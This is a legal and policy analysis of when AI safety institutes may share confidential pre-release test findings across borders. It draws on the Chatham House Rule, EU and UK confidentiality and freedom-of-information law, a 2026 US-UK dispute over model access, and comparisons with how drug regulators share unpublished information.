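The EU's member of the Network, the AI Office, works under confidentiality rules written for regulators. Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires the Commission, national authorities and everyone else involved in applying the Act to respect the confidentiality of the information they obtain in that work. In particular, they must protect trade secrets, source code, inspections, national security and classified information. The same duties cover everything that developers of the most capable general-purpose models hand over under their obligations to assess and reduce serious risks.

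Article 78 of the EU AI Act has applied since 2 August 2025, a year before most of the Act, as Article 113 provides. The European Union amended many other provisions in July 2026 but left Article 78 unchanged.

Paragraph 5 matters most to the Network because eight of its ten members are outside the EU. It allows the Commission and EU member states to exchange confidential information, where necessary, with "regulatory authorities of third countries" (countries outside the EU), but only if they have already concluded confidentiality arrangements with those authorities "guaranteeing an adequate level of confidentiality".

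The Rule alone does not count as such an arrangement, because it would let a counterpart publish a developer's secret the next day. No arrangement that permits this can guarantee adequate confidentiality, even if everyone follows it. The best argument for the Rule is that "arrangements" is a loose word that need not mean a treaty or a contract. The paragraph also allows multilateral arrangements, so the ten institutes could perhaps adopt a short text together at a meeting. The Rule together with a firm limit on content might qualify, but the limit would provide the confidentiality.

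Even with a stricter written agreement, the recipients must be regulatory authorities. CAISI is part of NIST, a non-regulatory agency, and AISI is a research organisation. The Commission could argue that the term includes any public body with an official role in overseeing AI. That reading would suit the purpose of the article, which the European Commission's *Recital 167* describes as "trustful and constructive cooperation", although the recital is about cooperation within the EU. A cautious lawyer would not rely on that reading until a court rules on the point.

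Paragraph 4 preserves the authorities' existing rights and obligations to exchange information and spread warnings, which gives them a narrower way to help counterparts. The AI Office could therefore probably warn other governments that a model had weak safeguards without sending them the developer's files.

The July 2026 amendments added Article 75a, which gives the AI Office powers to investigate certain AI systems, including many whose provider also built the underlying model. Information that the Office collects under that article "shall be used only for the purpose of this Regulation". This further limit would make it hard for the Office to pass its own test results to the Network as a scientific courtesy.

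An institute outside the EU that sends a finding to Brussels cannot count on much control over it. Paragraph 3 requires authorities to consult the originator before disclosing some security-sensitive material about AI used in policing, border control or asylum. But this requirement covers only exchanges among EU authorities, and the originator cannot veto disclosure.

### Requests from the press and the public

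In the United States, anyone may ask a federal agency for its records under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), and the agency must release them unless an exemption applies. Exemption 4 protects trade secrets, along with confidential commercial or financial information that the agency obtained from a "person", a term that includes companies.

The leading case on the exemption arose when the *Argus Leader*, a South Dakota newspaper, asked the Department of Agriculture how much each shop in the country received through the food stamp programme. The department refused. A trial judge ordered release because the figures would not cause the shops substantial competitive harm, which was the test many courts had used since 1974. A retailers' association took the case to the Supreme Court, which rejected that test in 2019. The Court held that commercial information is confidential at least where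 its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. Three justices would still have required some genuine harm.

The ruling makes it easier for CAISI to protect what developers tell it, but it also gives developers a reason to be careful about the Rule. If a developer let CAISI share its information under the Rule alone, it would be allowing nine other institutes to repeat that information to anyone. A journalist's lawyer could then argue that the developer no longer kept it private.

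British law offers a similar right of access. The Freedom of Information Act 2000 covers government departments, and AISI is part of one. It began in the science department, and the government's page on the AI Security Institute now lists it under the Cabinet Office. Parliament exempted another government research body, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, from the Act when it created that agency in 2022, but it has not exempted AISI.

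Three of the Act's exemptions suit a finding from the Network:

- **Section 27** covers information whose release would be likely to harm Britain's relations with another state. It also covers confidential information obtained from another state, and defines "confidential" in nearly the same words as the Official Secrets Act.
- **Section 41** covers information that an authority obtained from someone else, if releasing it would be a breach of confidence that a court would act on.
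- **Section 43** covers trade secrets, and information whose release would be likely to harm someone's commercial interests.

Under sections 27 and 43, the authority must release the information unless the public interest in withholding it outweighs the public interest in releasing it. Section 41 has no separate balancing test, but courts consider the public interest when they decide whether a disclosure would breach confidence.

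None of the exemptions mentions the Rule, and no leading decision seems to have depended on it. The Rule probably does more to protect the identities of the people at a meeting than the content. A speaker who lets her listeners use what she says would struggle to claim that releasing it was a breach of confidence. She would have a better claim over the release of her name, which the exemption for personal data might also protect, especially if she is junior.

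The name of a participant's employer is harder to protect than the participant's own name, because organisations have no personal data. In one case before the Information Commissioner's Office, which handles complaints about refusals, the requester wanted a full list of an event's attendees and the notes or recordings. The requester asked for the organisations and a description of the people if the authority could not give names. The Rule forbids participants to reveal affiliations, but a public body that received such a request would need an exemption in the Freedom of Information Act to refuse it.

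### How British decision-makers have treated similar claims

Tribunals have not always accepted the argument that disclosure would make officials less candid. The Solicitors Journal's *Williams v FCDO* describes a 2026 tribunal decision about a briefing pack for David Cameron's visit to China as prime minister in December 2013. The Foreign Office argued that release would have a chilling effect on officials' advice, but the tribunal found the argument too unspecific and ordered the release of parts of the pack. Those notes were more than twelve years old, so an institute would have a stronger case for withholding a recent test finding, but it would still have to explain what its officials would stop saying.

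Governments have had more success withholding records of talks with other states. Brendan Montague requested the minutes of working groups in which Britain and other countries prepared for trade after Brexit. As the Upper Tribunal recounts, the first tribunal decided that the public interest narrowly favoured keeping the minutes secret under section 27 and the exemption for policy-making. It considered the dates of meetings and bare agendas separately. An institute that holds notes of a Network meeting should expect the same treatment, with a separate decision on each kind of information. In 2025, the UK Supreme Court ruled in the same case that an authority may add together the public interests behind several exemptions, which helps an institute with both diplomatic and commercial reasons for secrecy.

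The decision closest to a case about AI test results is ICO's *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2026), which concerns a request for the evaluation of pilot tests of AI tools used on asylum applications. The Commissioner accepted that the Home Office could withhold the evaluation under the policy-making exemption and section 41. The decision suggests that government evaluations of AI can stay secret, at least while ministers are still making policy. The ICO (2025) also accepted national security as a ground for withholding information in a case about the 2024 general election, where it did not uphold a complaint about the science department's redactions to a report.

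Claims of commercial harm fail when the authority ignores what the public already knows. The Treasury refused to reveal the total it had paid Lord Morse for a review of a tax charge, but his daily rate and the end date of his contract were public. The ICO found that the Treasury had wrongly relied on section 43 and had offered no evidence to strengthen its case. If developer D had announced model M and its launch month, an institute could not easily argue that releasing the name would damage D.

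No published decision appears to concern AISI's own test results. The closest thing is a parliamentary question about whether AISI had received early access to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta, as it had to Google DeepMind's Gemini 3. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a collection of parliamentary answers, the minister (Narayan, 2026) declined to give "a running commentary on models being tested" because of commercial and security sensitivities, but said that AISI aims to publish results where it can. A minister may answer a parliamentary question in such general terms, but to refuse a freedom-of-information request the department would have to cite an exemption, which the requester could challenge.

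### The Binyam Mohamed case

Judges can also order publication, even of material that a foreign intelligence service supplied in confidence. In 2002, Pakistani authorities arrested Binyam Mohamed, an Ethiopian who had lived in Britain. He later passed into American custody and was sent to Guantánamo Bay. In 2008, facing charges before a US military commission, he asked the English courts to make the British government hand over documents that supported his account of torture.

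The High Court ruled in his favour that August. Seven short paragraphs of the judgment summarised what American officials had told British intelligence about his treatment in 2002, including that they had deprived him of sleep, shackled him and played on his fear of disappearing. The judges at first left these paragraphs out of the published version. The Foreign Secretary, David Miliband, argued that publishing them would break the "control principle", another name for originator control.

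The High Court changed its mind in October 2009 and decided to publish. The government appealed, but all three Court of Appeal judges upheld publication, according to the court's *Summary of the judgments given on 10 February 2010* (2010).

By then an American court had already made the substance of the paragraphs public in another detainee's case, and Miliband said this was why the judges ordered publication. According to the Foreign and Commonwealth Office (2010), he told the press that the judgment had otherwise upheld the control principle, which the court agreed was integral to intelligence sharing. The government had kept a principle that judges would take seriously, but the judges treated it as one factor to weigh and still decided for themselves whether to publish. The White House said it was deeply disappointed and that the ruling would complicate intelligence sharing.

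Parliament responded with the Justice and Security Act 2013. The Act stops courts from ordering disclosure of "sensitive information" in claims like Mohamed's, where someone seeks documents from a body that was involved, even innocently, in another's wrongdoing. Sensitive information includes anything that came from an intelligence service. A minister can add other material by certifying that its release would harm national security or international relations. A court can review the certificate only on limited grounds.

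The Act also lets judges in civil cases hear evidence without showing it to the other side if disclosing it would damage national security. Ministers argued that foreign partners needed reassurance and that the government could not otherwise use secret evidence to defend itself. Many of the special advocates, the security-cleared lawyers who represent the excluded party's interests, opposed the change as unfair because they generally cannot discuss the secret evidence with that party.

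The 2013 Act gives AI findings less protection than it gives intelligence. Suppose M helps someone attack a British hospital, and the hospital sues D and asks the court for AISI's records of A's warning. Neither institute is an intelligence service, so the records would not automatically count as sensitive. The hospital would also probably use the ordinary rules on obtaining documents from third parties, which the Act's ban does not cover. The government could object that release would harm the public interest, and the judge would weigh that harm against the hospital's need for the evidence. The judge would give little weight to a promise to follow the Rule, except perhaps as evidence that A spoke freely because it expected not to be named.

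### Model M in Washington, London and Brussels

The table below assumes that A shares its finding under the Rule alone, without D's consent.

| Institute | What it could probably withhold | What it might have to release | Could sharing be an offence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, if it tested M | What D supplied; the failed safeguard, if classified | The score and cost that CAISI measured | Yes, unless some law authorises it |
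| AISI, if it tested M | What D supplied; the failed safeguard; probably the score before launch | The score after launch | Not if it is part of the official's duty |
| AISI, if it received the finding | The failed safeguard; the speaker's name | Parts that A left recipients free to use; possibly the list of institutes present | Possibly, for an unauthorised leak |
| The AI Office, if it received the finding | Anything whose release would harm security or international relations | Parts that no longer threaten a protected interest | Mainly a disciplinary matter |

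A CAISI official who reads out the result to nine counterparts may break the Trade Secrets Act. Her lawyers could argue that "8 of 10 runs" is a fact about model M's abilities and reveals nothing about developer D's processes or operations. That argument is reasonable for the score but weaker for the failed safeguard, because explaining how the safeguard fails also reveals how D built it.

If a journalist requested the same score under FOIA, CAISI might have to release it, because Exemption 4 covers only information obtained from a person and CAISI measured the score itself. In 2010 an appeals court rejected the Federal Reserve's attempt to use the exemption for records of its emergency loans to banks, partly because the Federal Reserve had generated that information. A release that FOIA requires is authorised by law, so it would not break the Trade Secrets Act. An official could therefore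 lose her job for telling a counterpart the score in confidence, even if CAISI would have to give it to a newspaper that asked. CAISI could try to withhold the score by arguing that it would reveal what D had told CAISI, or the government could classify the score if its release would damage national security.

If AISI tested M, section 41 would again be hard to apply to the score, because AISI did not obtain it from anyone else. Before launch, AISI could argue under section 43 that releasing the score would harm D commercially, and under the national-security exemption that attackers could use details of the safeguard. The commercial argument would weaken once M was on sale. Officials already share some results abroad as part of their work. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* lists international counterparts among the groups AISI discusses its findings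 with.

If AISI received the finding, it could use sections 27 and 41, but how well they worked would depend largely on A's terms. If A had written "in confidence, for the institutes only" at the top, AISI could cite those words to a requester. If A had relied on the Rule alone, AISI would have to argue that A obviously expected secrecy even though the terms allowed publication. That argument might still succeed for the failed safeguard, because the danger to the public is plain.

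The AI Office may already know that M exists, because developers must notify the European Commission when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models, as the Commission explains in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. If the AI Office uses A's finding in its supervision, Article 78 will protect the finding, but an EU resident may request it under the EU's law on access to documents. That law requires the Commission to refuse if release would undermine public security or international relations, and to consult outside authors when the answer is unclear. A could object to release but not block it, unless the document carried a high enough security classification. An official who leaked the finding would face disciplinary action under the EU's staff rules, and perhaps prosecution under national law if the Commission lifted her immunity.

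These requests would rarely produce an answer before M's launch. American and British bodies have 20 working days to reply, or about four weeks, and often take longer. The Commission has 15 working days, the same three weeks that A has, and can extend the deadline. By the time a reply came, the main things left to protect would be the test method and the failed safeguard, if D had not repaired it.

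## Who decides whether a result is shared before a model is released

Even where the law lets Institute A share its finding, three bodies can prevent this. Developer D can refuse permission or deny A access to its next model. The government of D's home country can put pressure on D and give orders to its own institute. A itself can choose not to share the finding, because the Network's mission statement creates no duty to share.

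These bodies can stop an institute from accessing the model, which it would need to run its own tests, or from learning the results of someone else's tests.

| | How it can keep model M from a counterpart | How it can keep A's finding from a counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Developer D | Declines to hand M over | Refuses consent, or warns A that it will get no more models |
| D's home government | Asks or orders D to hold M back | Classifies the finding or forbids sharing, if A is its own institute; otherwise leans on A's government |
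| Institute A | Cannot, because M belongs to D | Says nothing |

The EU's AI Office depends on these bodies less than the other members do, because European law requires developers to give it some information about their most capable models.

### What the access agreements say about passing results on

In August 2024 the US institute signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI, which promised it access to their major new models before and after release. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) describes the memoranda as not legally binding, so either company could stop cooperating without breaching a contract. NIST's announcement, *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, adds that the institute planned to suggest safety improvements to the companies "in close collaboration" with its British counterpart.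 The two institutes could hardly have done that without discussing their test results, so both companies must have expected a foreign government to learn at least some of them.

Those memoranda are no longer current. In May 2026 CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and a spokesperson told Axios that the partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI now "reflect updated MOUs" (Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026)). NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says the new agreements support "information-sharing" but does not say with whom. Experts from across the US government may take part in the tests, some of which can happen in classified settings. Developers often supply models with their safeguards reduced or removed. By then, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on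 unreleased models.

The 2026 announcement names no foreign institute. CAISI may not have dropped its promise to work with the British, since press releases leave things out. But a foreign institute that wanted to hear CAISI's results could no longer cite a public commitment by CAISI and the companies to include it.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) also gets early access through voluntary agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others, the Reuters journalist Paul Sandle reports. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, said in an interview that these agreements covered almost every frontier model. AISI says its work includes informing "allied governments" about emerging capabilities and risks, which could mean giving them either a general briefing or M's exact score. Neither institute appears to have published the clauses that would settle whether it may share a result before release.

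The two institutes also have an agreement with each other, which their governments signed in April 2024. FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute* describes it as a memorandum on working towards a common approach to testing. The governments said the institutes would share information about the capabilities and risks of AI models, which is broad enough to include a finding, but the joint test they planned was on a publicly accessible model. The memorandum cannot oblige a developer to agree to anything, and it does not entitle the other eight members of the Network to what the two institutes tell each other. It also predates the renegotiated agreements with the companies, which may have narrowed what CAISI can pass on.

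In a June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, President Trump told agencies to design a voluntary framework for "covered frontier models", which the director of the NSA designates after classified tests of their cyber capabilities. A developer that joins gives the US government access for up to 30 days before "other trusted partners" receive the model, and the government helps to choose those partners. Nondisclosure and use requirements apply to the government's access. Agencies are to share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but the order does not mention foreign institutes.

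If D were American and the government took its full 30 days, D would have to finish M at least 51 days before launch to give a foreign institute the three weeks that A has in the example. A developer in a hurry might not wait that long.

### The dispute of September and October 2026

For several months before AISI lost its access, the White House had been taking control of who could use new models. On 12 June the Department of Commerce ordered Anthropic to suspend worldwide access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, within ninety minutes. According to *Combined FOIA Requests* (2026), by the American advocacy group Protect Democracy, the department cited its export-control powers. It later let a few "trusted partner" organisations use Mythos 5 again, and lifted the controls on 30 June. Meanwhile, the White House asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small set of government-approved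 partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance. By mid-July, Constantin's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (2026) described power as shifting from the companies to the government.

In September Anthropic announced Mythos 5.1 but did not give it to AISI. Anthropic said in the announcement that the model was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations", and that the company was working with the US government to extend access to more domestic and international partners as quickly as possible. On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna.

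Two days later Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies not to share their new models with AISI until US authorities had tested them. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counts this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, writes that a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. AISI could presumably use the September models like any other customer once they were on sale. But it had lost the chance to test them before release, and customers do not get versions with the safeguards removed.

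A senior American official told Politico that the companies are American and that having the US review models first "has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". If so, the policy was probably only a few months old. The official also cited security; Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) reports that the White House wanted to make sure US systems were secure before partners received the models.

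The security reason is serious. A model that finds flaws in software endangers anyone who has not yet fixed them, and a government will want its own networks fixed first. But AISI was not going to attack American systems, so the danger would have had to come from a leak or theft at AISI. Thieves might have found it just as easy to steal from the developers. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist at AISI, said in October that the AI companies' security would not stop an adversarial country from stealing their models.

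The British government mostly argued its case in private. Narayan had said in the interview that access gave Britain insight into frontier AI development, and that he would consider regulation if it seemed a better way to secure that insight. Anthropic declined to comment to Politico, and OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg, although Anthropic's announcement suggests that it would have liked to share Mythos 5.1 more widely.

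It is also unclear how much choice the companies had. Kelly and Stan write that the White House asked them to wait, but Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, writes that it ordered them to. The June executive order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance of models, which is more consistent with a request. But Anthropic had received a binding order from the same administration three months earlier, at ninety minutes' notice, so it had good reason to treat a request as more than a suggestion. When a developer holds back a model, outsiders may therefore be unable to tell whether the developer or its government decided to do so.

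On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its position and that AISI could again test unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It credited behind-the-scenes lobbying by Narayan. *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters report published in the Straits Times, describes the change as a softening of the American stance on international AI safety work. The White House, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters, and no official explanation seems to have followed.

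AISI has since tested GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra with their cyber safeguards disabled, which suggests that OpenAI is cooperating with the institute again. However, it is unclear from AISI's report whether it had GPT-6.2 Astra before launch.

The rules behind the dispute are still secret. Protect Democracy sued for the text of the voluntary framework, which the White House had completed by 1 August, and for the documents that identify the trusted partners. On 30 October the government replied that all 30 records it had found, 60 pages in total, were exempt from release. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) reports that the records include a seven-page document titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". The government refused despite an agreement the two sides had reached in September, according to The Information's *Trump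 Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. If a foreign institute loses access again, it may have no public text to appeal to.

### Findings without models

The White House asked the companies to hold back models but, as far as the reports show, did not tell CAISI to hold back findings. CAISI could in principle have tested Mythos 5.1 and told AISI the result while AISI waited for the model, though nobody has said publicly whether it did.

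Sumaya Nur Adan, Oliver Guest and Renan Araujo argue for this kind of sharing in the IAPS paper on the Network. If institutes share some of their results, each understands the risks better and they duplicate less work. Institutes can also stay well informed "even if only some of them have access to models for testing". Most members of the Network do not have that access.

A result is harder to withdraw than access to a model, though. D can cut off an institute's access to M immediately, but nobody can take back a score that nine institutes have already seen.

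Washington's security argument applies only to some findings. A score such as "8 of 10 runs" doesn't give anyone the means to attack an American network, so a government that held back M for this reason could still let the score be shared abroad. The argument does apply to a list of flaws that M had found in widely used software, because if the recipient leaked the list, attackers could exploit the flaws without access to M.

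Britain's classified briefing on the cryptography discoveries of December 2026 shows that a serious finding can reach a foreign government before it reaches the public. Nothing indicates that the British needed the unreleased models for the briefing, or that the Network was involved.

Adan and her co-authors had similarly suggested that institutes might best share test methods for national-security evaluations only where their governments already exchange intelligence and have suitable security. Four of the Network's ten members, the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia, belong to the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. If A were one of them and followed this advice, it would share with only three of its nine counterparts.

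### Thurnherr's two questions

Thurnherr's framework starts with information that would be useful to share because it builds trust, adds to other institutes' capacity or helps the members agree. It then asks two questions:

- Does the information include sensitive or proprietary material?
- If it leaked, could it advance research into AI capabilities or increase risks to national security?

If the answer to both questions is clearly no, the information is a "no brainer" to share. If either answer is unclear, the information falls into the "gray area", and the institutes should decide case by case. If either answer is yes, the information is generally "high trust" and should be shared with particular allies at most.

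Test results are "high trust" before a model is released because a leak could give valuable information to the developer's competitors and damage the developer's relationship with the institute. Thurnherr adds that rival states could use the results to erode the British or American lead. After release, the same results move to the "gray area". Anyone can then use the model and discover much of what the institute knew, so the developer has less to lose. The results do not become a "no brainer", because a developer may still resent an institute that shares unflattering details without asking.

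This reasoning works well for a finding as a whole. It works less well for the parts of one:

| Part of A's finding | Does it contain D's secrets? | Could a leak advance capabilities or harm security? |
|---|---|---|
| M's name and launch date | Yes, until launch | Very little |
| Score and cost | Yes, until others can test M | Possibly, by showing rivals and attackers what is feasible |
| Test method | Mostly A's own secrets | Yes, before and after launch |
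| How the safeguard fails | Yes, before and after launch | Yes, especially if M goes on sale with the fault |

The name and the score become safer to share once M launches, as Thurnherr's tiers imply, but a description of the failed safeguard becomes riskier to share. Before launch, hardly anyone outside D can use M, and a leak would do little damage if D then repaired the fault. If D launches M without a repair, users could follow the description to get past the safeguard. A should therefore not assume that waiting is the cautious choice for every part of its finding.

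Thurnherr anticipates some of this and writes that future work should split the categories more finely. The paper also suggests that institutes could share less detailed versions of sensitive reports on cyber incidents at AI companies. A could likewise share a less detailed account of the safeguard.

Another limit of the framework is that it covers only the interests of the British and American institutes, so harm to people in Kenya or Japan counts only if it eventually affects those institutes, for instance through lost trust. A Kenyan official would probably weigh the risks differently.

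### Should A tell its counterparts?

The case for sharing the finding before M's release depends on three claims:

1. Counterparts that cannot test M need a warning before launch.
2. They can do something useful with the warning in the time left.
3. The risk to A's future access to models is small enough to accept.

A counterpart has reason to want a warning about M even if D does not plan to sell it in the counterpart's country, because an attacker elsewhere can use M against a hospital there. The need is smaller if D gives the warning itself, as OpenAI did when it disclosed Astra's cyber abilities in August. It is also smaller if D starts with a limited release, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.1, because counterparts then have longer before most attackers can get the model. A's warning matters most when D plans a wide launch and is keeping quiet about the fault. Non-attribution does not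 affect this need, because B's country needs the warning equally whoever gives it.

A warning is of little use to an institute with no staff to prepare tests and no contact at its country's cyber agency. It is also of little use if it arrives late, and getting permission to share it takes time. Suppose D, D's home government and A's managers each need a week to decide. If A asks them one after another, the last answer arrives on the day M launches, whereas asking all three at once leaves A's counterparts two weeks before the launch.

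Non-attribution makes a finding harder to act on. An official at institute B who missed the meeting and does not know that the finding came from institute A cannot ask A how the safeguard fails or tell her cyber agency how far to trust the result.

Adan and her co-authors warn that companies might be less willing to make voluntary agreements with an institute if they know it will share the results more widely. If they are right, an institute could lose future access by sharing results, even if nothing leaks. They also caution that some results bear on national security, so governments may not want all the members to have them.

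The danger is plausible, but its size is hard to judge. There appears to be no public case of a developer cutting off an institute because of a leak. The best-known interruption, in September 2026, followed a request from the developers' own government. Developers also benefit from the tests, which find faults before customers do, and would lose some goodwill by pulling out. If Britain made access compulsory, a threat to withdraw would be much weaker, as Thurnherr notes of any institute that gains the power to compel access.

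The number of recipients matters more than the timing. Assume again that each counterpart has an independent 2% chance of leaking the finding, and suppose D would end A's access after half of all leaks. Telling all nine would give A about an 8% chance of losing its access. Telling only the three best placed to act would cut that to about 3% and keep most of the benefit. These figures are invented, but they show why Thurnherr's option of sharing with particular allies is attractive, at least to A. The other six would learn about the safeguard on launch day or later, and might reasonably question the Network's purpose.

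Non-attribution does little to protect A from losing access, because D knows which institutes it sent M to. D would also have more reason to refuse consent if A relied on the Rule alone, because the Rule lets participants use what they hear. If D is American, the Rule would not hide A from the US government, because CAISI belongs to the Network and its officials may be in the room when A speaks.

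## How medicines, nuclear and financial bodies share unpublished findings

Other companies before Developer D have worried about what a government's testers will tell foreign colleagues. Drug companies give regulators trial results and manufacturing secrets before a medicine goes on sale, and regulators in different countries discuss them with each other. Nuclear operators let engineers from other companies look for weaknesses in their plants. Securities regulators send each other bank and trading records while an investigation is still secret.

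A finding is usually dangerous because of its content, and knowing its source helps recipients judge it. If this is also true outside AI, we would expect experienced bodies to tell recipients who supplied a finding and restrict what they may do with it, which is the opposite of the Chatham House Rule.

### What the American drug regulator may tell foreign governments

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a company may sell a medicine in the United States. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) assesses medicines for the European Union. Both review medicines before they go on sale, so they are the closest match to an institute testing an unreleased model.

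By default, American law would prevent the FDA from sharing documents confidentially with foreign officials. Under a federal regulation, 21 CFR 20.89, anything the FDA tells a foreign official has the same status as something it tells a member of the public. Another rule entitles everyone to any record that the FDA has released to anyone. Without an exception, the FDA would have to give a document it had sent to officials in Brussels to any newspaper that asked for it.

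The regulation then makes exceptions. The main one covers confidential commercial information, including commercial information that appears in the FDA's own reports. The FDA can share it in two steps:

1. The foreign agency states in writing that it has the legal authority to keep the information secret. It also promises not to disclose it unless the company agrees in writing or the FDA confirms that it is no longer confidential.
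2. A senior FDA official determines that the company has authorised the sharing, or that it would serve public health for the foreign government to know about the product's safety, efficacy or quality.

The second step lets the FDA share a company's commercial information against the company's wishes. A separate route allows foreign scientists to take part in a joint review on the FDA's premises. The FDA keeps physical control of the information, and the visiting scientists must sign a confidentiality commitment and declare that they have no disqualifying financial interest.

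Manufacturing trade secrets have more protection, and the regulation generally requires the company's express written permission to share them. Congress added two exceptions in 2012, which appear in GovInfo's *Title 21—Food and Drugs*. The FDA may share trade secrets from a factory inspection with a foreign government that could obtain them under its own powers. It may also use trade secrets to alert a foreign government to a drug that will probably cause serious harm or death. In both cases, the head of the FDA must first certify that the government has the authority and "demonstrated ability" to protect trade secrets, and the government must sign a written agreement.

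| What the FDA wants to share | Does it need the company's consent? |
|---|---|
| Commercial information | No, if sharing serves public health |
| Trade secrets from a factory inspection | No, if it has certified the recipient, which may use them only for civil regulation |
| Trade secrets about a drug likely to cause serious harm | No, if it has certified the recipient |
| Other manufacturing trade secrets | Yes, except for some visiting scientists |
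| An application under joint review | Yes, for each application and each agency |
| Its own draft rules and guidance | No, once it has removed any commercial information |

If model M were a drug and Institute A were the FDA, A could probably send the score to its counterparts on public health grounds without asking D. An explanation of how the safeguard fails might reveal how D built it, so A would need D's permission or good reason to think that M would cause serious harm. CAISI seems to have no comparable regulation on which parts of a finding it may send abroad.

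### The commitments of 2017

The EU and the United States have had confidentiality arrangements for medicines since 2003. These arrangements did not allow a complete exchange of information, according to an EMA statement quoted in Applied Clinical Trials' *Europe and US Regulators Increase Cooperation*. In August 2017 the two sides announced new commitments that let them exchange full inspection reports, including trade secrets.

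The EU's commitment, which the FDA publishes, names the EMA and the European Commission's health directorate as the two bodies that may receive the information. They may share it with each other, but may pass it to a national regulator in the EU only if that regulator has its own arrangement with the FDA covering the same information. Until then, the EMA could continue sharing material other than trade secrets. Brennan (2017), in *EMA and FDA to Begin Sharing Commercially Confidential Information*, reports that the FDA had to sign a commitment with each EU country before that country's inspectors could see an unredacted report.

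A national regulator that has signed an agreement may still have little freedom to share information within its own country. The Spanish medicines agency has agreed with the FDA that if it needs to tell Spain's regional authorities something based on FDA information, it will use general terms, remove anything non-public and show the FDA the text first.

The EU bodies may use trade secrets from inspections only for "civil, administrative regulatory purposes", so they cannot use them in a criminal case. They promise to tell the FDA promptly if a court or parliament seeks the information, as far as this does not harm the inquiry. But they cannot promise to override the EU's law on public access to documents, and say only that they will rely on its exceptions "in good faith". The FDA promises not to publish what it receives unless the owner agrees in writing or the European source states in writing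 that the information is no longer confidential.

American law helps the FDA keep its promises of secrecy to foreign governments. Under changes made in 2012, the FDA can refuse freedom-of-information requests for certain drug information that a foreign government supplied voluntarily, on condition of secrecy and under a written agreement. The protection covers information about inspections, investigations and drugs that may cause serious harm. It ends after 36 months unless the agreement sets another date, and Congress and the courts can still demand the information.

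According to the FDA's *International Agreements & Information Sharing*, the commitments do not oblige either side to share anything. They also state that the parties do not intend to create legal rights or obligations. An institute could therefore sign a similar text and still withhold a particular finding.

### Regular calls about safety concerns

The regulators exchange much of this information in groups called clusters. One covers pharmacovigilance, the monitoring of medicines for harmful effects once patients are using them. Its members are the European Medicines Agency (EMA), the FDA, Health Canada and Japan's medicines agency. The EMA's *Pharmacovigilance Cluster* (2026) describes how members warn each other about emerging safety concerns and planned regulatory action before they decide or publish anything.

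The members hold regular video calls of up to two hours and normally discuss at most six topics. They propose topics a week ahead, but can add an urgent one shortly before the call. They produce only agendas and short action points, but may use existing documents such as assessment reports. The chair tells everyone if outsiders are present. Nobody may disclose what they hear "without prior authorization of the members that provide such information".

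That condition is nearly the reverse of the Rule, and it works only if recipients know who supplied the information.

Another cluster discusses medicines that are still in development. Under the European Medicines Agency's (EMA) *Terms of reference for the Rare Diseases Cluster (RDC)* (2026), officials from the EMA, the FDA and Health Canada may discuss candidate drugs for rare diseases, including how to design the trials and which patients to include. They leave out trade secrets when they discuss manufacturing. The same confidentiality terms apply.

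Institute A's call to its nine counterparts would be much like one of these meetings. The agencies can discuss products before a decision, in small groups and at short notice, because they settled the terms beforehand instead of negotiating them for each drug.

### Project Orbis and the company's consent

In Project Orbis, the agencies go further and review the same cancer drug together. The FDA started the project in May 2019, and FDA's *Project Orbis* now lists eight partner agencies. They include regulators from Australia, Canada, Japan, Singapore and the United Kingdom, so six of the Network's ten members, counting the United States, already have regulators that review cancer drugs jointly.

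The FDA asks its partners whether they want to join a particular review and tells the company which ones do. The company then sends an authorisation letter for each agency. The FDA's *Model Owner's Authorization* is a template in which the company names the agency, identifies the product, limits the sharing to a stated purpose and agrees not to hold the FDA responsible for any injury the sharing causes. If the company later applies to sell the same drug for a second use, it has to write new letters.

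The agencies hold regular calls, and the FDA shares its data analysis with the others. To avoid duplication, they usually show each other their questions before sending them to the company. But each agency makes its own decision. In the first joint review, Canada approved a slightly different use from the one the United States and Australia approved, according to FDA's *Project Orbis Frequently Asked Questions*.

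The amount of cooperation depends on timing. MHRA's *Project Orbis*, guidance from the British medicines regulator, distinguishes three types:

| Type | When the company applies in Britain | What the British regulator can do |
|---|---|---|
| A | Within 30 days of applying to the FDA | Review alongside the FDA and perhaps decide at about the same time |
| B | More than 30 days later | See the FDA's reviews and join its meetings, but decide later |
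| C | After the FDA has decided | Read the FDA's completed reviews |

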